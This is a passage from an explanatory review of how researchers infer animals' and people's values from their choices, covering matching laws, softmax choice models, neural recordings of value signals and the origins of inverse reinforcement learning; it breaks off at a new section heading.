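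Because Baum's law uses the logarithms of the reward rates, it predicts that choices depend on the ratio between the rates. If both keys double their output, from 30 and 10 rewards an hour to 60 and 20, the ratio stays the same and so does the predicted choice probability. Under a softmax rule applied to the rates themselves, choices depend on the difference, which doubles from 20 to 40, so an animal that chose A 75% of the time before the change should choose it 90% of the time afterwards.

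These rules make nearly the same predictions for Herrnstein's experiment, because it held the total amount of food constant. A difference rule tuned to predict 75% of choices for A when A supplies three quarters of the food predicts 68% when A supplies two thirds and 81% when it supplies five sixths. Matching predicts 67% and 83%. The gap is larger only when A supplies all the food, where the difference rule predicts 90% and matching predicts 100%.

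### From averages to single choices

It is hard to tell from an average how an animal chooses. A pigeon that repeats A, A, A, B and a pigeon that picks A at random three times out of four both choose A 75% of the time. To distinguish them, a researcher has to predict each choice from the events before it. Neuroscientists wanted such predictions because they recorded brain activity while the animal made one decision after another.

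Two studies of this kind appeared in the November 2005 issue of the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, which had also published Herrnstein's pigeon experiment. In one, *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, Lau and Glimcher (2005) gave two monkeys a series of separate choices, with rewards arranged much as in Herrnstein's experiment. Within a session, one option gave rewards more often or in larger amounts for a block of trials, and then the balance changed without any signal. Once the monkeys had adjusted to a new block, their choices undermatched the frequency of reward but matched its size.

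Lau and Glimcher then predicted each choice with a logistic regression. Lee, Huh and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Signals Related to Outcome Evaluation Are Stronger in CA1 than CA3*, write it out for rats choosing between the left and right arms of a maze:

ln[P(left) / P(right)] = Σ αⱼ [Rⱼ(left) − Rⱼ(right)] + Σ γⱼ [Cⱼ(left) − Cⱼ(right)] + bias

Here j is the number of trials back, from 1 to 10. Rⱼ(left) is 1 if the rat got a reward on the left j trials ago, and 0 otherwise. Cⱼ(left) is 1 if the rat went left j trials ago, and 0 otherwise. The weight αⱼ is the influence of a reward from j trials ago, and γⱼ is the influence of a choice from j trials ago, whether or not it was rewarded.

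This is again the logistic rule, with the score difference computed from the animal's past rewards and choices. The researcher knows this full history and estimates only the weights, much as McFadden estimated how strongly commuters respond to cost and travel time. Lau and Glimcher cite Luce's 1959 book, Herrnstein's paper and the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, so these lines of work were connected by 2005.

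Recent rewards influenced the monkeys' choices more than older ones did. Lau and Glimcher were surprised to find that the monkeys' past choices also affected their next choice, separately from the rewards they had brought. The model reproduced the monkeys' average behaviour within a block, their adjustment after a change and the pattern of successive choices only when it included terms for both past rewards and past choices.

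Corrado, Sugrue and colleagues (2005), in *Linear-nonlinear-poisson models of primate choice dynamics*, also studied two monkeys, which earned juice by looking at one of two coloured icons on a screen. Each icon delivered juice on a variable-interval schedule, at a rate that kept changing. Their model has three stages. A filter adds up the past rewards from each icon, giving less weight to older ones, and the total serves as the icon's value. A choice function converts the difference between the two values into the probability of choosing each icon, and a random draw decides the choice.

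The filter fell steeply at first and then slowly. Saito and colleagues report the fit as a mixture of two exponential curves, each with a time constant (the number of trials over which a weight drops to 37% of its starting level). For one monkey, the time constants were 2.2 trials (40% of the weight) and 17 trials (60%). For the other, they were 0.9 trials (25%) and 12.6 trials (75%). In this fit, about half of the total weight for each monkey fell on the last five trials, and roughly a sixth fell on trials more than twenty back.

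Corrado and colleagues had previously modelled the same data with a single exponential filter and a ratio rule, which gives each icon a probability equal to its share of the recent reward. The difference rule and the new filter together described the choices better. The two rules' predictions differ most when recent rewards have been scarce. Suppose the filtered rewards are 0.3 for one icon and 0.1 for the other, and both rules predict 75% for the better icon. If the values fall to 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio rule still predicts 75%, but a logistic difference rule with the same steepness predicts only 53%. So behaviour that looks like Herrnstein's ratio over a long session can come from a process that uses the difference between the filtered rewards on each trial.

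### When habit looks like value

Past choices influence an animal's next choice separately from past rewards, which makes it harder to infer value from behaviour. An animal can collect a reward only from the option it chose, so its record of rewards overlaps with its record of choices. Anyone who fits a model with only past rewards will therefore mistake some of the animal's repetition for a response to reward.

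If a monkey ignores reward and repeats its previous choice 73% of the time out of habit, the true weight on reward is zero. But a logistic model whose only term is the reward on the previous trial will give reward a weight of 1, because the monkey repeats 73% of its rewarded choices, which is log-odds of 1. The model also predicts that the monkey will repeat 50% of its unrewarded choices instead of the actual 73%, but this error can't be seen from the fitted weight alone. Adding a term for the previous choice fixes the model, because the unrewarded trials determine that term and the weight on reward falls to zero.

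A tendency to switch has the opposite effect. If the true weight on the last reward is 2 and the weight on the last choice is −1, the monkey repeats a rewarded choice 73% of the time and an unrewarded one 27% of the time. The reward-only model again gives a weight of 1, half the true value. An animal that ignores reward can therefore produce the same estimate as one that responds strongly to it.

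The problem may also affect the long memory that Corrado and colleagues found, because their filter includes only past rewards. If the monkeys tended to repeat choices over many trials, this habit could account for some of the filter's slow part.

Habit also helps explain why animals undermatch by different amounts. Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, analysed about 189,000 choices by 16 mice and 88,000 by four monkeys. Standard measures, such as how often the animal won and how often it repeated a winning choice, accounted for 31% of the variation between blocks in deviation from matching in mice and 34% in monkeys. Adding two measures of how far the animals repeated themselves beyond chance raised the figures to 48% and 49%. Existing reinforcement-learning models predicted individual choices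 reasonably well but could not reproduce this variation in matching.

An animal's past choices may influence its next one partly through the movement it made rather than the option it chose. In *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects*, macaques judged visual displays. When each answer always required the same movement, the animals tended to switch after a rewarded choice. When the experimenters separated the answer from the movement, past choices barely predicted the next one. The result may not carry over from perceptual judgements to foraging, but it suggests that researchers can reduce this confound by varying how the animal responds.

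Studies of people have the same confound. *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes* applies Lau and Glimcher's regression to people choosing between abstract patterns for points. The regression includes terms for past choices, partly because earlier reports had suggested that patients with this damage keep repeating an old choice. Without those terms, a patient who kept choosing a pattern that no longer earned points could appear to value it.

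### Does matching maximise reward?

If animals match because matching earns the most food, their choices reveal what they are trying to get, but the link between choice and reward is less direct if they match even when another strategy would earn more. Experiments with variable-interval schedules are poorly suited to distinguishing these possibilities, because matching is close to the best strategy on those schedules.

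Suppose a monkey makes one choice per trial. At the start of each trial, option A gains a drop of juice with 30% probability if it is empty, and option B does so with 10% probability. The juice stays until the monkey takes it. Always choosing A earns 30 drops per hundred trials. Choosing B at random on 21% of trials earns about 35, because B often has a drop waiting. No other fixed rate earns more, and this rate also satisfies matching, since B then supplies 21% of the juice. A monkey that could keep count would earn about 36 drops by repeating the cycle A, A, A, A, B.

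Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, analysed a general class of schedules in which reward rises with responding but levels off. Throughout this class, matching and maximising share some predictions, such as a linear relationship between the response rates on any two schedules. Finding this relationship therefore does not show which rule the animal follows.

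On other schedules, the rules predict different choices. Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009), in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*, treat a single animal's successive choices as moves by different players, each of whom cares only about the immediate reward. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, no player can gain by changing only their own move. An animal in such an equilibrium can satisfy Herrnstein's matching law and still earn less in total than it could by taking later rewards into account. Some behaviour also satisfies the law without being an equilibrium. They expect that experimenters will never observe such behaviour, so they propose the equilibrium as a stricter version of the law.

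Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation*, had two monkeys choose repeatedly between two targets. Every correct response earned some water, no reward accumulated at the unchosen target, and switching carried no penalty. One target gave more water on average, by a ratio of 3 to 1 or 1.5 to 1, and the targets swapped roles every 7 to 17 trials. At 3 to 1, the monkeys chose the better target 73.5% and 71.9% of the time, close to the 75% expected from matching. At 1.5 to 1, they chose it 60.0% and 61.6% of the time, compared with an expected 60%. They would have earned more water by choosing the better target more often.

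But this is matching to the average size of the rewards on offer, while Herrnstein's law concerns the rewards an animal obtains. A monkey that chooses the better target 73.5% of the time when the average rewards are 3 to 1 gets almost 90% of its water there, so by Herrnstein's definition it undermatched heavily. The evidence that the monkeys gave up reward holds under either definition.

Kubanek and Snyder fitted a model that weighs the last three rewards from each target and passes the difference in value through a logistic curve. When they chose the model's parameters to maximise reward, the curve became much steeper and the model earned substantially more water. They suggest that monkeys don't have so steep a curve because neurons are noisy. In their simulations, making the comparison steeper required an exponentially growing number of neurons. This would explain why monkeys earn less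 than the maximum, but the evidence comes from simulated neurons. In Corrado and colleagues' task, by contrast, the parameters fitted to the monkeys' choices were very close to those that earned the most within the class of model they used.

An animal could produce these data without choosing at random. Saito and colleagues simulated a chooser that always takes the option with the higher estimated chance of reward. Its estimates are based on the false assumption that its choices don't affect later rewards, and they allow for reward rates that may change at any time. In a task with changing reward rates, it produced approximate matching, with some undermatching, and its dependence on past rewards had a fast and a slow part like those of the real monkeys. A softmax curve can therefore describe the choices of an animal that never chooses at random, because the researcher doesn't know the animal's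 estimates exactly.

### Letting a computer find the rule

In all these models, a researcher decided in advance how rewards and choices should change the animal's preferences. Recent models learn more of this from data. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. A recurrent network carries a few numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and its outcome. In a conventional model, these numbers are the options' values and the researcher writes the formula that updates them, whereas the network learns how to update its numbers during training.

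The tiny networks often predicted choices better than conventional models with a learned value and a softmax rule, and about as well as larger networks. Because the tiny networks used so few numbers, the researchers could plot how a reward or its absence changed each animal's preference and compare the plots with existing theories.

Castro and colleagues (2025) searched for readable formulas instead. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, a language model wrote short computer programs, and the search kept and revised the ones that best predicted the data. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best hand-built model for each species.

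Both methods still end with a softmax that turns scores into probabilities. With only two options, a softmax can fit any probability, so the improvement comes from better modelling of how experience changes the scores. This improvement is evidence against the simpler theories of value learning, but it doesn't test Luce's rule. The scores in these models also need not represent values. If a network predicts habitual choices well, its scores will reflect the habit, and a researcher who wants to know what the animal values still has to separate habit from value.

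## 1999 to 2011: looking for the inferred values in the brain

A model that predicts an animal's choices well gives each option a score on each trial, but its success doesn't establish that the animal's brain contains anything like those scores. In the late 1990s, neuroscientists began to look for them. Their method, often called model-based analysis, has three steps:

1. Fit a model of learning and choice to a record of choices and rewards, usually by maximum likelihood.
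2. Run the fitted model through the same record and write down the hidden value of each option on each trial. If a slot machine has a value of 50 points and pays 70, and the fitted learning rate is 0.3, its value on the next trial is 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 56.
3. Test whether brain activity rises and falls with these values from trial to trial.

The first two steps don't use brain recordings, so a match in the third is evidence that the choices alone could not provide. But other things also rise and fall with a fitted value, including the animal's attention, its readiness to move and the probability of its choice, and brain activity that follows any of these can look like a value signal.

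### Dopamine and choice probabilities

The slot machine in step 2 paid 20 points more than expected. This difference is a reward prediction error, and many learning algorithms use it to update values. *Efficient coding and the neural representation of value*, a 2012 review by Louie and Glimcher, describes how researchers connected it to dopamine. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once a monkey has learned that a picture predicts the juice, the neurons fire in a burst when the picture appears instead. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops at the moment it was due. Read Montague and colleagues recognised this pattern as a reward prediction error.

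A prediction error can change values, but a chooser also needs some way to act on them. In 1998, Egelman, Person and Montague, in *A Computational Role for Dopamine Delivery in Human Decision-Making*, proposed that dopamine serves both purposes. In their model, a person deciding between two buttons considers one and then the other. Turning from A to B changes the expected reward from w(A) to w(B), where w is a button's learned value, and produces a dopamine signal equal to the difference. The signal sets the probability of stopping there and pressing B:

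P(stop at B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m[w(B) − w(A)]))

The constant m plays the same role as the inverse temperature β, and Egelman and colleagues note the link to the softmax rule. The curve gives the probability of stopping at each look, not the probability of the final choice. If the chance of stopping is 73% at B and 27% at A, and the person alternates between them from a random start, they will press B 79% of the time.

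Egelman and colleagues tested the model on 66 people, who each chose between two buttons, A and B, 250 times. The reward for each press depended on the button and on how often the person had pressed A in their last 40 choices. In one version, always pressing A earned the most, but 14 of 25 people settled near the mixture at which the two buttons gave equal rewards, as did the simulated network.

This is weak evidence about dopamine, which the experiment didn't measure. Any rule that favours the better immediate reward will tend towards the same mixture. Egelman and colleagues varied m from 3 to 50 and the network still converged on that mixture, so the result does little to establish how steep the choice curve is.

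### Parietal neurons and eye movements

Other researchers recorded from neurons while monkeys made choices. Many recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps turn what a monkey sees into eye movements. An LIP neuron fires most for targets in one part of the visual field, called its response field, so researchers can treat it as representing one possible eye movement.

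Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, showed monkeys two target lights, one of them inside the response field of the neuron being recorded. A central light then changed colour to show which target the monkey had to look at for juice. Every 100 trials or so, the experimenters changed how much juice each eye movement earned. One neuron fired more when a movement earned 0.26 ml than when the same movement earned 0.09 ml. In 62.5% of 40 neurons, firing varied with the target's share of the juice at some point in the trial. In other blocks, the amounts stayed fixed but one target was more likely to be correct, and firing varied with this probability in 75% of 20 neurons. These effects were strongest before the central light changed colour. Once the monkey knew where to look, firing mostly reflected the upcoming movement.

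In another experiment the monkeys could choose either target. Platt and Glimcher estimated the value of a movement as the difference between the rates of reward from the two targets over the previous ten trials. Firing varied with this estimate in 56% of 36 neurons.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because Platt and Glimcher tested each neuron in six intervals of the trial and counted it if any of the six tests was significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, 26% of neurons with no connection to value would have counted. Still, 56% is well above that, and the average effect across all 36 neurons was also significant early in the trial.

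Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004), in *Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex*, used a fitted ratio-rule model instead of the ten-trial difference. Corrado and colleagues improved on this model a year later. The model reproduced the monkeys' choices, and the firing of parietal neurons varied with the relative values it produced. The ratio rule and the later difference rule often give similar values, so firing that varies with one will usually vary with the other to some extent.

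In all this work, the monkeys also chose the more valuable target more often, so a neuron that tracked the probability of choosing a target would have produced similar results. Dorris and Glimcher tried to separate value from choice probability with the "inspection game" in *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability of Action* (2004). In this game, an employee can work for a guaranteed wage or shirk for a larger but risky one, and an employer can pay to check. The monkey played the employee against a computer. A green target gave a guaranteed reward, and a red one gave a larger reward unless the computer inspected.

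At a Nash equilibrium of this game, both players randomize their choices. The employer inspects just often enough to make shirking and working equally valuable to the employee, since otherwise the employee would always take the better option. If inspection becomes more expensive, the employee should shirk more often, but the two options should remain equally valuable. In theory, raising the cost of inspection from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the rate of shirking from 10% to 90%.

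The monkeys chose the risky target more often as the cost rose, though their choices changed less than the theory predicts. The average firing of 52 LIP neurons stayed the same at all five costs. It also stayed the same in 22 neurons when the experimenters doubled every reward. Dorris and Glimcher concluded that firing followed relative value, since it followed neither the probability of the choice nor the absolute amount of reward.

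This conclusion depends on Dorris and Glimcher's assumption, taken from game theory, that the monkeys valued the two options equally. They had no separate measure of this, and the average amount of water the monkeys got from the risky target, relative to the certain one, did change with the cost of inspection. If an employee shirks 90% of the time, a game theorist would infer that shirking and working are equally rewarding, but an analyst using the softmax rule would infer that shirking has a reward 2.2 points higher. Neural activity that fits one of these inferences may therefore not fit the other.

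### The value of juice

In a 2006 study, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad gave monkeys choices with a clearer trade-off, between two juices in amounts that varied from trial to trial. A monkey might prefer apple juice to grape juice when the amounts are equal, but choose three drops of grape over one of apple. The amount of grape at which it becomes indifferent measures the relative value of apple.

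Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, later ran a similar experiment with water and sugar water and fitted the choices with a logistic curve. If A is the preferred drink and q is the amount on offer, we can write the curve as

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + [ρ q(A) / q(B)]^η)

Here ρ is the relative value of A, measured in amounts of B, and η is the steepness of the curve. In one session ρ was 2.2 and η was 2.1. According to the fitted curve, the mouse would choose one unit of B over one unit of A 16% of the time, two units of B 45% of the time and four units 78% of the time.

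This is Baum's generalised matching law with the amounts on offer in place of the rewards obtained. The steepness η corresponds to his sensitivity, and ρ to his bias. Because the experimenter knows the amounts, the curve also provides a unit for measuring value, which choices between poems could not. The unit is meaningful only if value rises in proportion to amount. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) makes this assumption explicit.

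Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used the relative values to interpret recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. They found three groups of neurons. "Offer value" cells responded according to the value of one of the juices on offer, "chosen value" cells according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and "taste" cells according to which juice it chose. These variables explained the neurons' activity better than many alternatives, including the total value and the difference in value. Unlike the parietal neurons, these cells were unaffected by where a juice appeared on the screen or which eye movement the monkey made to get it.

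Later studies extended the result to other trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review evidence that orbitofrontal neurons combine the amount of juice with its delay, or with the physical effort it requires. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and neurons' firing varied with the value inferred from that exchange. Brain imaging in people found related signals in choices between money and food, between amounts and delays, and in hypothetical decisions about how many lives to try to save. The human signals were often closer to the midline of the brain than the monkey neurons, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai could not explain the difference.

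### Four slot machines

*Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006) applied the whole three-step method to people. Fourteen volunteers in a scanner repeatedly chose among four slot machines for points they could exchange for money. Each machine's average payoff drifted at random, and individual payoffs varied around it. Volunteers could learn a machine's current value only by playing it, so someone who always played the machine that seemed best would miss improvements in the others. In interviews afterwards, 11 of the 14 said they had sometimes tried different machines to find out which was paying most.

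Daw and colleagues assumed that people learned the payoffs with a Kalman filter, which tracks an estimate for each machine and how uncertain that estimate is. After each payoff, the filter moves the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, and the fraction is larger when the estimate is more uncertain.

They combined this learning model with three choice rules. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, a person usually chooses the machine with the highest estimate and otherwise picks at random. Under the softmax rule, the higher a machine's estimate, the more likely the person is to choose it. The third rule is a softmax that adds a bonus to the estimates of machines whose payoffs are uncertain. The table gives an invented example in which the first two rules give the best machine the same probability. The softmax has a β of 0.1 per point, and machine D, which the person has not tried for a while,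 has an uncertainty bonus of 20 points.

| Machine | Estimated payoff | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax | Softmax with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| B | 50 | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| C | 40 | 12% | 9% | 7% |
| D | 30 | 12% | 3% | 20% |

Daw and colleagues compared the rules by how probable each made the volunteers' choices. The softmax did much better than the epsilon-greedy rule, which establishes that people's departures from the best machine depended on value. The bonus did not justify its extra parameter, because its best-fitting size was close to zero. Because all four machines were always available, the experiment couldn't test whether removing one would leave the odds among the others unchanged.

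Daw and colleagues then used the fitted softmax model to calculate, for every trial, the probability of choosing the machine that the person actually chose. Using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, they found that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose and fell with this probability. A small region on the side of the frontal lobe was more active for less probable choices. Activity in the striatum, a region that receives many dopamine connections, matched the prediction errors from the same model.

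Daw and colleagues also labelled each choice as exploitation if the person took the machine with the highest estimate and as exploration if they took another. Of the 4,161 choices, 1,515 (36%) were exploratory. Two regions were more active during exploration, one at the front of the frontal lobes and one in the parietal cortex. No region was significantly more active during exploitation. Daw and colleagues suggested that people explore by overriding a tendency to take the best option. They saw this as a problem for theories in which the brain adds an uncertainty bonus to value, because exploration would need no separate system under those theories.

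These labels depend on the model. If a person remembers a payoff that the Kalman filter has largely discounted, they may choose the machine they believe is best and have the choice labelled as exploration. A choice made through inattention would get the same label. Daw and colleagues checked that neither reaction times nor switching between machines could explain the difference in activity, but brain scans cannot correct a wrong estimate of what the person believed.

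### Separating value from choice probability

Daw and colleagues interpreted the orbitofrontal signal as a prediction of reward, because in the softmax model a chosen option's probability is a relative measure of its value. This interpretation is reasonable, but with two options the choice probability is a logistic function of the value difference, so a signal that tracks one will also correlate with the other.

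Louie and Glimcher (2010), in *Separating value from choice*, used delay to distinguish them. Monkeys chose between rewards that arrived after different delays, and their choices revealed how quickly each animal discounted a reward it had to wait for. A common formula for this kind of discounting divides the amount by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. Take a monkey with k = 0.25 per second that chooses between one unit of juice now and two units later, using a softmax rule with β = 5:

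| Delay | Value of the later reward | P(later reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.00 | 99% |
| 1 second | 1.60 | 95% |
| 3 seconds | 1.14 | 67% |
| 5 seconds | 0.89 | 36% |

The first second of delay lowers value by 0.40 units but choice probability by only four percentage points. Between three and five seconds, value falls by 0.25 units and choice probability by 31 points. If a neuron's firing tracks value, it should drop most steeply at short delays, where the monkey's choices hardly change.

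Early in the trial, LIP neurons tracked each monkey's own discounted value, and in a direct comparison value explained their activity better than choice probability did. Later in the trial, they came to signal the movement the monkey had selected. Whether the neurons appear to encode value or the decision therefore depends on when the researcher measures, and an average over the whole trial would mix the two signals.

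### Values that depend on the other options

The neurons Dorris and Glimcher recorded did not change their firing when all the rewards doubled, which suggests that LIP activity depends on what else is available. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher measured this dependence in *Reward-value based gain control* (2011). A monkey saw one, two or three targets, each worth a different amount of water. Whenever the neuron's own target was present, its value was the same, and only the alternatives changed. More valuable alternatives reduced the neuron's firing. When its own target was absent, they pushed its firing further below the resting level.

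The formula that best fitted the data is called divisive normalisation. Neuroscientists had already used it to explain how neurons in the visual cortex respond less to a stimulus when there are others around it. In Louie and Glimcher's review it takes this form, where b and s are constants:

firing for option i ∝ [V(i) + b] / [s + the sum of V over all the options]

It fitted better than either the difference in value between the targets or the option's share of the total value, which is the form of Herrnstein's matching law.

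Suppose options A, B and C have fixed values of 10, 8 and 6, with b = 0, s = 2 and the resulting firing rates multiplied by 100. If only A and B are available, the denominator is 2 + 18 = 20, so their neurons fire at 1000/20 = 50 and 800/20 = 40. Adding C raises the denominator to 26, and the rates fall to about 38 and 31. If choices follow a softmax rule applied to the firing rates, with β = 0.1, A is chosen over B 73% of the time without C. With C available, A gets only 68% of the choices that go to A or B. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though the values of A and B have not changed.

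The violation comes from combining division with a softmax, which depends on the difference between the two rates. Division makes that difference smaller, which changes the odds. It leaves the ratio between the rates unchanged, so a chooser who picked in exact proportion to them would still obey Luce's rule. Louie and Glimcher point out that the effect depends on the noise in neural firing, since noise can more easily reverse a smaller difference. They also cite experiments, in species from insects to humans, in which adding a poor third option changed the relative preference between two better ones.

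An analyst who collected only pairwise choices would be unlikely to notice this. In the same example, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 78% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, and the normalised chooser does choose A that often. But when all three options appear together, Luce's rule predicts that A, B and C will get 68%, 25% and 7% of the choices, while the normalised chooser gives them 60%, 28% and 13%. Webb, Glimcher and Louie build normalisation into an economic model of choice in *Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, so that an option's valuation can depend on the other options offered.

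Normalisation is compatible with a fixed reward function, since V is constant throughout the example. But it means that someone who estimates rewards from one set of options, without modelling how the options influence each other, may mispredict choices from another set.

Orbitofrontal neurons depend on context in a different way. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that a cell that tracked the value of juice A responded the same way whether the alternative was B or C, which they called menu invariance. This seemed to conflict with earlier work by Léon Tremblay and Schultz, in which 40 of 65 reward-sensitive neurons responded differently to a reward depending on what else was available in the same block of trials.

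Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs of juices from trial to trial, whereas Tremblay and Schultz kept one pair for a whole block, which gave the neurons time to adjust. Later recordings supported this explanation. When a juice's value ranged from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 2, the cells spread roughly the same range of firing over the wider range of values. If they adjusted completely, a firing rate halfway up a neuron's range would mean a value of 5 in the wider range and 1 in the narrower one. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, full adjustment takes at least 10 to 20 trials. Because of this adjustment, firing rates do not provide the fixed unit of reward that choice frequencies lack.

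### Do value neurons exist?

The first objections concerned parietal neurons. People and animals pay attention to valuable things, and LIP neurons also respond to whatever draws attention. Leathers (2015) describes an experiment designed to separate value from attention, in which monkeys chose among options that promised rewards or threatened penalties of different sizes. A large penalty has low value but is highly salient. Leathers and Carl Olson had reported in 2012 that LIP neurons responded strongly to both large rewards and large penalties, as they would if they signaled salience. In their review, Louie and Glimcher say they think LIP activity reflects both value and attention, and they doubt that the brain fully separates the two, since they nearly always occur together.

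In 2018, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein raised a statistical problem with the evidence for neurons in the striatum that track the value of a particular action. Using standard methods, they found many apparent value neurons among simulated cells whose firing drifted at random, and in recordings from experiments unrelated to the values they tested.

The error arises because learned values and the firing rates of many neurons both change slowly. Two slow, unrelated series will often rise or fall together over a single session. If each keeps 90% of its deviation from its mean from one trial to the next, 400 trials contain about as much information about their correlation as 42 independent trials. A standard test that assumes 400 independent trials will then give a significant correlation about half the time, instead of the intended 5%.

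Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also argued that some supposed value neurons might instead track the probability of choosing an action. The activity of a neuron that tracks the probability of going left will correlate with the value of going left, even if the brain never computes that value separately.

The statistical objection is a greater concern for experiments that changed rewards in long blocks, such as Platt and Glimcher's, than for the choices between juices, where the amounts varied unpredictably from trial to trial. Slow drift should produce as many negative correlations as positive ones. Dorris and Glimcher compared the firing of 48 neurons with a trial-by-trial estimate of value and found significant positive correlations in 23 and negative ones in six, an imbalance that drift alone would be unlikely to cause.

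In 2021, Eun Ju Shin, Min Whan Jung and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus with tests that allow for slow drift. They found that drift could not account for all of the action-value signals, which were mixed with signals about other aspects of the decision. This counters the claim that the signals are entirely a statistical error, but it does not establish that the brain uses them to choose.

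Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv made a broader objection in the same year, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*. They questioned whether the brain normally assigns options a value on a common scale and then compares them. An animal can choose as if it had such values without computing any, and they proposed that animals may instead learn directly which action to take. After a reward, the brain could strengthen the tendency to repeat an action without storing an estimate of the action's value. Activity related to that tendency would still correlate with the value an analyst infers. In 2025, small neural networks that Ji-An and colleagues fitted to behaviour often predicted choices better than models built around learned values, which makes this alternative more plausible.

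The strongest evidence for value neurons comes from choices that require a trade-off. When a monkey chooses between juices, a single neuron's firing can combine the type of juice with its amount in the same proportion as the monkey's choices do, wherever the juice appears. A tendency to repeat rewarded actions does not easily explain this. Kuwabara and colleagues point out that the rodent studies casting doubt on value signals did not include such trade-offs.

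Studies of brain damage can help show whether a region contributes to choice, which a correlation alone cannot establish. Monkeys normally choose a food less often after eating their fill of it. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex greatly weakens this effect but leaves basic food preferences and many other abilities intact. In a study by Nathalie Camille and colleagues, people with orbitofrontal damage were more likely than others to choose food A over B, B over C and C over A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this as a sign that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values.

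More cycles could result from damaged values, but also from less reliable comparisons of intact values. If three foods have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax chooser with β = 1 will choose in a cycle 13% of the time. Halving β with the same rewards raises this to 21%.

Kuwabara and colleagues tested both possibilities by using light to silence the corresponding brain area in seven mice. The choice curves became shallower, so the mice chose less consistently, and the relative value of the two drinks changed erratically from session to session. Neither measure changed in three control mice, whose neurons did not respond to the light. But another laboratory had silenced the same area in rats performing a similar task and found no disruption. The mouse neurons also followed the value of the offer on the left or right instead of the value of a particular drink, as neurons in monkeys do. The area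 seems to matter for choices between drinks in mice, but these differences make it risky to generalise to all mammals or all tasks.

Recent work on risk also complicates the idea of a stable value in the brain. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference on parietal magnitude* (de Hollander, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) scanned 30 people as they chose between a certain payment and a 55% chance of a larger one. The amounts appeared one after the other as clouds of coins, so people had to remember the first while looking at the second. The researchers expected the remembered amount to be noisier than the visible one. A person who allows for noise should move an uncertain estimate towards the average of the amounts seen before, which makes small payments seem larger and large payments seem smaller.

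People's choices changed as this account predicts. When the gamble came first and the stakes were lowest, people were indifferent between the two options when the risky payment was about 1.7 times the certain one. Someone who maximised average winnings would be indifferent at 1.8 times. At the highest stakes, people needed about 2.7 times as much. The average at low stakes suggests a slight taste for risk, but its margin of error includes risk neutrality. The aversion to risk at high stakes is much clearer.

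In de Hollander and colleagues' model, people's apparent attitude to risk changes with the size of the stakes and the order of presentation because the precision with which they perceive the amounts changes. An analyst who assumed that people saw the amounts accurately would conclude that their attitude to risk itself had changed. The scans provide some support for the model. When the signal for the first amount in the right parietal cortex was noisier, people chose less consistently and moved further from risk neutrality towards risk-seeking. In the basic softmax model, noise only flattens the choice curve, and the better option is still chosen more often. In de Hollander and colleagues' model, noise also changes which option a person tends to choose, so an analyst who ignores it can infer the wrong order of rewards as well as the wrong size of the differences.

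## 1998 to 2016: working backwards from behaviour to reward

Neuroscientists inferred values from choices so they could look for those values in the brain. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this kind of inference a research problem in its own right, which he called inverse reinforcement learning. A researcher observes how someone acts and infers the reward, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies the reward and the system learns how to act.

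Russell introduced the idea in a short conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, while asking whether reinforcement learning is a good model of how animals and people learn. Russell argued that answering this question requires finding out what reward signal, if any, the behaviour is optimising.

The abstract also mentioned that economists had worked on the same problem. In 1987, John Rust studied when the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced worn engines, and used those decisions to estimate the hidden cost of keeping an old one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes this work as extending McFadden's logit model from single choices to sequences in which each choice affects what happens later.

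Both fields use a framework called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (situations), the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for taking each action in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The analyst usually knows everything except the reward.

### The foraging bee

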